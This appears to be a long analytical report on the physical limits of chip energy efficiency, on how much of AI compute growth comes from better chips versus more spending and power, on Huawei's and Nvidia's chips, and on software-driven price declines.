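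The published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, contains another error, because it matches a calculation that uses the voltage V instead of V². Squaring the voltage gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The error doesn't seem to affect the final estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, since the ranges can produce an average that high only if the voltage is squared.

The low end of the range for switching energy is a more serious problem. With a barrier of 7 kT, about one switching event in 1,400 would go wrong, and the circuits needed to correct so many errors would use much of the energy saved. The highest efficiencies in the distribution are therefore unlikely.

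### Why moving data costs more than calculating

Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs from earlier work. They are rough figures that vary between chips.

| Event | Energy (femtojoules, 10⁻¹⁵ joules) |
|---|---|
| Leakage from one transistor in the time it takes to switch | 0.001 |
| Switching a CMOS gate | 0.1–100 |
| Storing a bit in DRAM | 10 |
| Brief short circuit when an inverter switches | 20 |
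| 16-bit floating-point operation | About 150 |
| Moving a bit across a chip | 600 |
| Moving a bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | About 5,000 |

By these figures, moving a 16-bit number across a chip takes as much energy as 64 operations on it, and fetching it from DRAM takes the energy of 530 operations.

The gap has grown because smaller transistors need less energy, while a centimetre of wire needs about as much as before. The wire's capacitance stayed at around 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, and the industry roadmap expected no improvement over the following 15 years. Better insulation between the wires could reduce it by at most a factor of four, by replacing silicon dioxide with empty space. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Placing the wires further apart also lowers the capacitance, but it makes the chip larger and the distances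 longer.

The formula covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, so the 207-fold estimate leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory. For an agent, reading a 6.8-gigabyte KV cache at 5,000 femtojoules per bit takes 0.27 joules per token, and more efficient arithmetic would not reduce that. Engineers can reduce it without better transistors, for example by placing memory closer to the processor. *Maps for Energy Efficiency in Computing* (Shankar, 2023) similarly argues that transistors are already efficient and that the whole system can still be improved through memory, communication and routing.

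### How low the voltage can go

Lowering the supply voltage would save the most energy. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the cost of charging a wire 49-fold.

The theoretical minimum supply voltage for a CMOS circuit is 36 millivolts at room temperature, or 2(kT/q) ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. Even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts more on its gate to increase its current tenfold. With a supply of 36 millivolts, a transistor carries only four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for complex logic.

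Practical voltage limits are higher than theoretical ones. Ho and colleagues cite Zhai and co-authors, who found that a 16-bit multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, the circuit became so slow that the extra energy leaked during each operation exceeded the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Ho and colleagues also cite an estimated minimum of 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 volts to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 volts to drive enough current.

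The formula leaves out leakage, which may be a mistake at the lowest voltages. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion modern low-leakage transistors would leak only about 0.01 watts in total, but they say leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough. A transistor that runs on 0.1 volts also needs a low threshold voltage, and lowering the threshold by 0.2 volts would multiply leakage by about 2,000, to roughly 20 watts. That is more than the 3.4 watts the H100's entire workload would need at the estimated limit.

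*The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* calls for a new kind of transistor that switches fast enough at less than 0.3 volts. Lowering the voltage from 0.65 volts to that level would cut switching energy by a factor of at least 4.7. Some proposed designs rely on different physics, such as ferroelectric materials, and Ho and colleagues exclude those from their estimate.

### How much room the chips of 2026 have left

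The limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit arithmetic, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit and 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit. The table shows these limits divided by the efficiency of real chips, calculated from their peak speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | Power | Room left, 4-bit | Room left, 8-bit | Room left, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.7 kW | Not supported | 410× | 207× |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | About 1 kW | 470× | – | 130× |
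| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 1.8–2.3 kW (reported) | 240–310× | 120–155× | 130–170× |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | Over 2 kW (estimated) | Over 230× | Over 115× | Over 115× |

Chips are furthest from the limit in 4-bit arithmetic, because halving the number of bits has usually doubled their efficiency instead of quadrupling it. So designers may still be able to improve 4-bit circuits a lot.

If efficiency rises by 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 will take about 16 years, until 2038. At 55% a year, it will take about 12 years, until 2034. The lower rate is close to the recent pace of AI hardware, which was 34% a year for leading supercomputers and about 45% for Nvidia's chips. The higher rate is close to that of the world's top supercomputer, whose efficiency rose by 53% a year between 1997 and 2022. If we start from Rubin's 4-bit efficiency in 2026 instead, growth of 40% a year could continue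 until about 2042.

Those rates partly reflect the move to numbers with fewer bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 5 to 12% a year. TSMC's new processes reduce energy use at a similar pace. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take more than 40 years, so progress could slow long before efficiency reaches the limit.

The US Department of Energy's EES2 programme aims to make microelectronics 1,000 times as energy-efficient over two decades, or about 41% better each year (Kaarsberg, 2024). The 1,000-fold target is nearly five times the central estimate for CMOS arithmetic, although the programme also covers gains outside the processor.

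The limit also caps how much computing a given amount of money can buy, however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity lets an H100 perform about 5 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations at its peak speed. At the estimated limit, the same dollar would buy 10²² operations. For now, the price of the chip matters much more than the price of electricity.

### What the industry roadmap expects

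The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a forecast by engineers from chipmakers, their suppliers and research institutes. Its chapter on transistors looks 15 years ahead (IRDS, 2024). *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) reproduces some of its projections.

| | 2025 | 2031 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.65 V | 0.6 V | 0.6 V |
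| Gate length | 14 nm | 12 nm | 12 nm |
| Transistor type | Gate-all-around | CFET | CFET |

The lower voltage would save only 15% of the switching energy by 2031 and nothing more after that. An older edition, IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), projected that energy per switching event would fall by about 11% per node, or by roughly half over the six nodes from 2020 to 2034. The industry's usual target is a reduction of more than 30% per node.

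The roadmap still projects rising density, mainly through stacking, which makes heat a bigger problem. The 2020 edition projects that a chip could run at 2.9 gigahertz in 2034, but would have to average 0.8 gigahertz to keep its power density constant. *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm* (Hiramoto and Wakabayashi, 2024) also identifies power density as one of the most serious problems, but concludes from the roadmap that CMOS will keep advancing for some time.

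TSMC's stated power savings for N2 and A14 would together nearly halve a circuit's energy use by 2028, a larger reduction than the roadmap predicts, but the two forecasts aren't directly comparable. TSMC compares circuits at the same speed, so it can lower the voltage when transistors get faster, whereas the roadmap assumes a fixed voltage for each node.

### Frank's tenfold limit

Michael Frank, a long-time researcher of low-energy computing, thinks conventional CMOS is much closer to its limits. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimate that the basic circuits can become only about ten times as efficient. Under the 2022 roadmap, efficiency would double by 2037, and Frank and Edwards expect perhaps another fourfold improvement before thermal noise becomes a problem.

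On the roadmap, the energy of a complete logic gate, including its wires and the inputs of the gates it drives, levels off at about 0.2 femtojoules around 2030, or nearly 50,000 kT. The wires and other overhead take 30 to 40 times as much of this energy as the transistors. Each gate also has at least two transistors, each with several nanosheets, which leaves roughly 200 kT per nanosheet. Another fourfold reduction would bring this to about 50 kT, where noise would begin to cause errors in an H100-sized chip.

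Much of the difference between Frank's estimate and that of Ho and colleagues comes from their assumptions about wires and voltage. If we put the roadmap's values (0.6 volts, 190 nanometres of wire per switch and today's wire capacitance) into the formula from Ho and colleagues, and use 300 switches per operation, the middle of their range, the limit drops from 207 times the H100's efficiency to about 11 times. That is almost the same as Frank's estimate. To reach the higher figure, engineers would have to shorten the wires, lower their capacitance and reduce the voltage well beyond what the industry expects by 2037.

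The two estimates also cover different things. Frank's limit applies to individual gates, but a chip can also become more efficient by using fewer gates per operation. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red and Frontier, the world's top-ranked supercomputers in 1997 and 2022. Frontier performed about 41,600 times as many operations per joule. Better devices contributed a factor of about 200, and better system design a further factor of 208. Ho and colleagues include some of these design gains in their range for the number of switches per operation. If an operation needed only 30 switches, even the roadmap's wires and voltage would allow about 100 times the H100's efficiency.

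The roadmap is the safer guide for the next ten years, because it describes devices that manufacturers have some idea how to make. Beyond that, its projections reflect engineers' expectations rather than physical limits. So a tenfold gain from better circuits, with a further gain from simpler designs, seems more plausible than a 200-fold gain from better circuits.

### Reusing the energy instead of losing it

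All these limits apply to chips that turn the energy of each switching event into heat. Landauer's principle doesn't require this if the chip never erases information. In reversible logic, every step preserves enough information to recover its inputs, so the circuit can run backwards and return its energy to the power supply.

The technique for recovering the energy is called adiabatic switching. An ordinary circuit connects a wire directly to the full supply voltage, whereas an adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually. If charging takes time t through resistance R, the heat is about (RC/t) × CV², where C is now the total capacitance. Doubling the charging time therefore halves the loss. Slowing the circuit further stops helping once the extra leakage exceeds the energy saved.

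Frank and Edwards calculated that adiabatic circuits could be up to about 100 times as efficient as the best conventional ones, or about 400 times at the same voltage. These are preliminary results for very low power levels, where chips run slowly, and they don't include the extra circuits that reversible designs need. Shankar notes that reversible gates require more transistors, communication and memory.

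Working hardware has achieved much less. Frank later joined Vaire, a British company that built a reversible test chip called Ice River. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip ran at 500 megahertz on a 22-nanometre process, with energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. A factor of 1.41 means a 29% saving, which matches the Science News figure.

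That is about what TSMC offers with one new node. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic simple and concentrated on the resonator, which recycles the energy. Vaire intends a second chip to come closer to conventional ones in performance, power and area.

### Computing with currents and light

Analog computing saves energy by using far fewer transistors. In a common design, a grid of memory cells stores a neural network's weights as electrical conductances. The chip applies voltages representing the inputs to the rows. The current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire, so the grid multiplies the inputs by the whole weight matrix in one step. This is also in-memory computing, because the weights never leave the cells that store them.

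A digital multiply-add, by comparison, takes thousands of switching events. At 40 attojoules each, 1,000 of them use 40 femtojoules, not counting the wires. The 2026 simulation study presents this difference as the main advantage of analog circuits, and discusses a cell with only two transistors and a capacitor.

In 2023 IBM demonstrated an analog chip with 35 million memory cells that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times the H100's 8-bit efficiency and slightly better than Rubin's. But a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights needed five of these chips, and large language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Analog results are also less exact, and converting them to digital form uses energy. These memory cells wear out with repeated writing, so they suit fixed weights better than an agent's constantly growing KV cache.

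Photonic processors calculate with light, which can cross a chip without charging a wire. In 2025 Lightmatter showed one that ran several standard neural networks. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little more than half the H100's efficiency. Lasers and the conversion between light and electricity use much of the power.

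Light is closer to practical use for moving data than for arithmetic. SEMIVISION reports that TSMC's co-packaged optics could cut the power used by connections about tenfold, a larger saving than the doubling in efficiency that TSMC has claimed elsewhere. Optical links don't change the limit on arithmetic, but they reduce the energy needed to move data between chips, which can be many times the energy used by the calculation itself.

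## How much of the growth in AI computing comes from better chips rather than more chips?

Better chips account for a little under half of the recent growth in the computing power that AI companies buy, and about a fifth of the growth in the computing used to train the largest models. Most of the rest comes from higher spending. Both shares follow from Epoch AI's published growth rates and vary considerably with the period and the measure. Better chips matter more where electricity is scarce, because computing can grow only as fast as the power supply and chip efficiency allow.

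### Epoch AI's growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, gives four rates that bear on the question.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for training frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | – |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 |
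| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Since 2023 |

The computing power sold in a quarter equals the money spent on chips multiplied by the performance each dollar buys. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow 1.68-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 44% of the growth and higher spending for 56%. Given the uncertainty in the 1.49 figure alone, the chips' share could be anywhere from 34% to 55%.

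### How Epoch AI measures performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The estimate comes from an exponential curve fitted to 12 quarters of data. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, so chips that sell more count for more. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance is operations per second times the number of bits in each number, as in the US export rules.

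The prices are rougher than the performance figures. Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips over the whole period, though it lowers the H100's from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look like better value than Nvidia's, whose prices include Nvidia's large profit.

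Epoch AI's quarterly data show that almost all of the improvement came after the middle of 2024.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.89 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

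Until mid-2024 most of the money went to the H100, whose price barely moved, and performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. Nvidia's customers then switched to Blackwell chips, which offer 1.7 to 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the average roughly doubled within a year. The trend of 49% a year therefore covers only one full change of generation, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016.

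The same data can be used to split the growth by year, with spending and performance measured over the same chips and months. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, the computing power sold rose 3.6-fold, and better chips supplied 29% of the growth. Over the following year it rose 2.8-fold, and better chips supplied 57%. Over the whole period from early 2023, when spending rose 16-fold, their share was only 25%. The 44% figure is thus a fair average for the years since 2024, but the share varies widely from year to year. It should fall when a generation of chips has been on sale for a while and rise when the next one arrives.

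The split is different when we count chips instead of dollars, because a new chip can be both much faster and much more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, which accounts for 28% of the growth.

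### Why training depends more on money

Computing for training has grown fivefold a year while its cost has grown 3.5-fold, so computing per dollar has grown 1.43-fold a year. That accounts for 22% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which developers got without paying more. This fits the longer record since 2010, in which the computing behind AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending.

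Part of the 1.43 comes from using chips more fully rather than from better chips. Chips in a large cluster spend some of their time waiting for data, and developers have slowly reduced that waste. Among 22 models with usable records, Epoch AI found that the share of peak speed achieved rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Removing that leaves a factor of 1.3, or 16% of the growth. Training computing is also a count of operations that ignores the number of bits, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double the count on the same hardware budget. The performance-per-dollar figure does adjust for the number of bits, so the 1.43 and the 1.49 measure somewhat different things.

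Developers have also made frontier training runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in computing since 2018 to longer runs. In a separate analysis of training hardware, it attributes 40 to 48% to more chips. That leaves 19 to 27% for better chips, which is consistent with the 22% from the cost figures. But a factor of 1.4 accounts for only 21% of fivefold growth, and using that number instead of a third would raise the share from better chips to between 31 and 39%.

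Training runs can't keep getting longer, because beyond about nine months a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. On present trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and everything else stayed the same, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, which would make training depend even more on spending.

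### When power is the limit

A buyer with plenty of money may still have nowhere to plug in more chips. The calculation then has to start from electricity:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computing per watt

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Their energy efficiency rose 1.34-fold a year, so their power use must have grown nearly 1.9-fold a year. Better efficiency accounted for 32% of the performance growth, and greater power use accounted for the other 68%.

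Suppose a data centre has 100 megawatts of power and cannot get more. Halving the price of chips would save the owner money but wouldn't let the site run more of them. TSMC promises that circuits made on each of its main new processes will need 25 to 30% less power for the same work. That would let the site do 33 to 43% more work, though the gain is smaller once memory and networks are included.

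Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt improved faster than performance per dollar, so Nvidia's progress has also helped buyers short of power more than those short of money. Their growth rates for all data-centre GPUs imply that 16-bit performance rose about 54% a year per watt and 41% per dollar. Nvidia claims a much bigger step for Rubin, with 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Rubin's peak 4-bit ratings give only 1.4 to 1.8 times the B300's performance per watt, so most of the claimed gain must come from particular workloads, comparison with an older Blackwell chip, or software.

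Power already limits where and how quickly companies can build in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt data centres take about two years to build. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* reports that new transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years, and that waiting times for critical grid equipment have doubled in three years. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. That is nearly as much as the 56 gigawatts of capacity that *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates for the whole United States at the end of 2026. But the forecast shortfall is a gap between plans and supply, and companies may narrow it by delaying some projects or generating their own power.

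### Huawei without the newest processes

China offers a test of how far more chips and electricity can replace better chips. US export controls keep Chinese factories from buying EUV machines and keep Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, from using TSMC. Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, a Chinese foundry whose best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin, fits about 224 million.

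Epoch AI compared the two companies' chips and their expected output in 2026. It assumed a price for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest chip.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 | |
| 4-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4 | 8 | 2× |
| Price | About $20,000 | About $40,000 | |
| 4-bit teraFLOP/s per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4× |
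| All AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| Their computing power, in H100s | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26× |

Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. On a logarithmic scale, 42% of the gap comes from making fewer chips and 58% from making weaker ones. Huawei compares better for agents, because decoding depends on memory bandwidth, and at these prices both chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

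Larger transistors directly explain only part of the Ascend 950's weakness. Rubin is 17.5 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. Its process is twice as dense and its two main dies cover about twice the area, which together explain a factor of four. Circuit design, clock speed and power explain the remaining factor of about 4.4. But the Ascend's older process also limits the size of its dies. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665, many of them made by TSMC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working ones from each wafer. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

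Memory holds Huawei back even more for now. About half of its 2026 chips will be the 950PR, a version for prefill that uses no scarce HBM and has only 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Another 430,000 will be older 910Cs that use up stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Better transistors alone would not remove this shortage, so the Chinese case is an imperfect test of how much transistors matter.

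Huawei compensates for less advanced chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis judged the chips a generation behind but the way Huawei connects them arguably a generation ahead. Tom's Hardware says the system draws 559 kilowatts, against 145 for the Nvidia rack, and is about 2.3 times less efficient. That means it does roughly 1.7 times the work for nearly four times the power.

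Huawei's newer Atlas 950 system can link 8,192 chips, but messages between distant chips have to share narrower connections. In Nvidia's GB200 rack, every GPU can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei specifies a 100-kilowatt power supply for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips. Each chip performs one petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so a cabinet using its full supply would deliver 0.64 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt. The GB200 rack, which dates from 2024, delivers about 2.5, roughly four times as much.

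### The data centre at Horinger

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study a large site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and concluded that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the towers showed which buildings were running. They then inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for delivery and installation.

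The three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at 7% of the computing power of the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's dashboard lists Colossus 2 as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, which would make the share 5%. The share would reach 7% with the fourth building, due to open in December 2026.

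Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the working chips at the site draw 170 megawatts, so each megawatt supports the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A GB200 rack provides about 1,240 per megawatt, or 2.6 times as many. This is close to the SemiAnalysis estimate in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient. With equal power, a Chinese data centre would have about 40% of the computing capacity of an American one.

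The next building may be less efficient still. Epoch AI projects that in early 2028 its Ascend 950DTs will add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s for another 135 megawatts, or about 270 H100s per megawatt. The 8-bit comparison leaves out some of the newer chip's strengths, including more memory bandwidth and support for 4-bit numbers. Even so, Huawei appears to be losing efficiency as it becomes less dependent on foreign factories.

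### Can China simply use more chips?

Jensen Huang has argued that China can combine four or ten times as many chips because its energy is practically free. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, and it plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

But to match Nvidia's 2026 output with its own current mix of chips, Huawei would need to make about 39 million chips, 26 times as many as it expects to. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 59 gigawatts. That would be more than double the capacity of all China's data centres, which Everlyn and colleagues put at just over 24 gigawatts, but only about 4% of the planned additions to the power supply. The electricity would be manageable, but the chips don't exist. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* makes the same objection, and adds that much of China's large chip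 industry makes simple car and appliance parts that can't run AI models.

Chinese developers therefore still depend on foreign hardware. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that they have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips, which they buy legally, smuggle or rent abroad.

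Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon in each package. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

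The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that American developers have about 16 times as much computing for training, but that their models lead by only about 6.5 months. The institute thinks the lead would be about 13 months if Chinese developers didn't use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). So a developer can make up for some missing hardware with software, at least when someone else has already built the better model.

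### How software lowers the price of a result

Better software lets a chip produce the same result with fewer operations. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect from how fast the cost of reaching a fixed test score fell, using price records from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on the test by the price per token. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

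| Test | Yearly price reduction | 90% interval | Open models only | Open models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | – | – |

Open models are the better guide to technical progress, because any company can run them and competition keeps their prices close to cost. After removing the gains from cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall in their prices to algorithms, which here include better training data and more efficient model designs. That leaves hardware accounting for about a quarter of the total fall in price.

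Their hardware adjustment seems to contain a small mistake. It assumes that the cost of a given level of performance falls 30% a year, but they cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which lowers the cost by only 23%. Correcting this would raise the GPQA figure for algorithms from 3.2 to 3.5, while using Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% would give 3.1, so the conclusion hardly changes.

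Prices fell fastest for high scores. On GPQA, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Although software made existing performance cheaper, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length. With cost held fixed, GPQA scores improved only about half as fast as they did when cost could rise.

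Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of nearly 1.8 came from something other than growth in computing capacity.

### Doubts about the software estimates

The threefold figure depends heavily on which models Gundlach and colleagues include. The hardware-adjusted reduction in cost on AIME drops from 3.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year when they include all the open models in their data, rather than only those that set a new record for score or cost. On GPQA, costs then rise slightly. The researchers reasonably argue that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed, but selecting models that improved on earlier ones also makes fast improvement more likely to appear. The SWE-bench result, the one closest to agents' work, is based on 13 price records and is compatible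 with no progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by a self-described non-expert, accepts the inference estimate but argues that most of the fall in price comes from distillation. Small models get better because developers train them on the outputs of ever larger ones, which take more and more computing to build. If so, the software gains come partly from earlier growth in computing hardware, and they would shrink if developers stopped building larger models.

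The essay is more sceptical of claims that training itself becomes several times as efficient every year. Some methods save more computing as models grow. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small model and 20 times as efficient in a large one. Developers who adopt it once and then only scale up will appear to make tenfold algorithmic progress, although the algorithm never changes. The essay puts true improvements to the learning method, excluding the transformer design that modern language models share, at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

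Gains can also be counted twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, loses efficiency because the chips spend longer waiting for each other, and then restores it with better code. The developer has more computing power but is no more efficient than before. Counting the extra chips as hardware growth and the better code as algorithmic progress inflates the total. The same happens when new chips support shorter numbers and programmers adapt their models to use them.

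As a check, the essay compares GPT-2, a language model that cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that reaches the same score for $73. The 600-fold saving over seven years might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from code that uses the hardware better, and 8 from better data. By these guesses, hardware accounts for 28% of the saving, close to its share in the price data.

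*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues half the weight in its average and splits the rest among three other measures, although it notes that most of them show faster progress. The wide spread of estimates matters less for chips than it may seem. Whether software improves twofold or fourfold a year, it multiplies what the hardware can do, and software progress still depends on new hardware to train the larger models that cheaper ones learn from.

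### Spending and power to 2030

Epoch AI says the growth in training computing, cost and power appears set to continue through 2030. This is plausible for the next year or two because companies have already committed the money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI, compared with $102 billion for their main Chinese competitors. The American total grew by roughly 76%, slightly faster than the 68% a year at which chip spending must grow to stay on trend. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times as many as Colossus 2 has now.

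If those companies' investment keeps growing by 68% a year, it would reach about $6 trillion a year by 2030, roughly a fifth of the current output of the American economy. At the current growth rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion by then. If the largest data centres keep needing 1.9 times as much power each year, they would grow from one gigawatt to about 12, more than a fifth of all American data-centre capacity in 2026. AI companies could pay for this only if their revenue grew at a similar pace, so spending growth will probably slow before the end of the decade.

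Training faces a tighter limit, because the computing it uses grows twice as fast as the computing power of the chips sold. Longer runs and numbers with fewer bits explain part of the gap, but the largest runs must also be using a growing share of the world's AI chips. That share can't exceed 100%, and the same chips are also needed to run models for users. Growth in chip sales has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

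The table shows how fast computing would grow if money or power became scarcer while chips kept improving at their recent rates, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year and performance per watt rising 34%.

| Yearly growth in spending or power | Computing, if money is the limit | Computing, if power is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend (68% for spending, 88% for power) | 2.5× | 2.5× |
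| 30% | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| 10% | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| None | 1.5× | 1.3× |

In the bottom row, all of the growth comes from better chips. Computing would then double every 1.7 years on a fixed budget, or every 2.4 years on a fixed power supply, instead of every nine months. Even these rates assume that chips keep improving as fast as they did while designers were still adding tensor cores, using shorter number formats and enlarging packages. If the only energy savings came from TSMC's new processes, the 1.3× in the bottom row would fall to about 1.1×.

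## What does slower scaling imply for when general-purpose agents arrive?

Slower scaling probably has little effect on when the first general-purpose agents arrive, but it could delay when most companies can afford them. The first agent needs only one developer with a very large budget, and spending has recently grown, and algorithms have improved, much faster than chips have. Wide use requires cheap chips, memory and electricity to run millions of agents at once. Forecasts based on hardware differ by decades, mainly because nobody knows how much computing an AI needs to match a person.

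### What counts as a general-purpose agent

A general-purpose agent can do many kinds of work from start to finish, but forecasters differ on exactly what qualifies. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses one of the strictest definitions of AGI (artificial general intelligence). Under this definition, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and companies must already use it on a large scale. An AI as intelligent as a person would not qualify if it cost thousands of dollars an hour.

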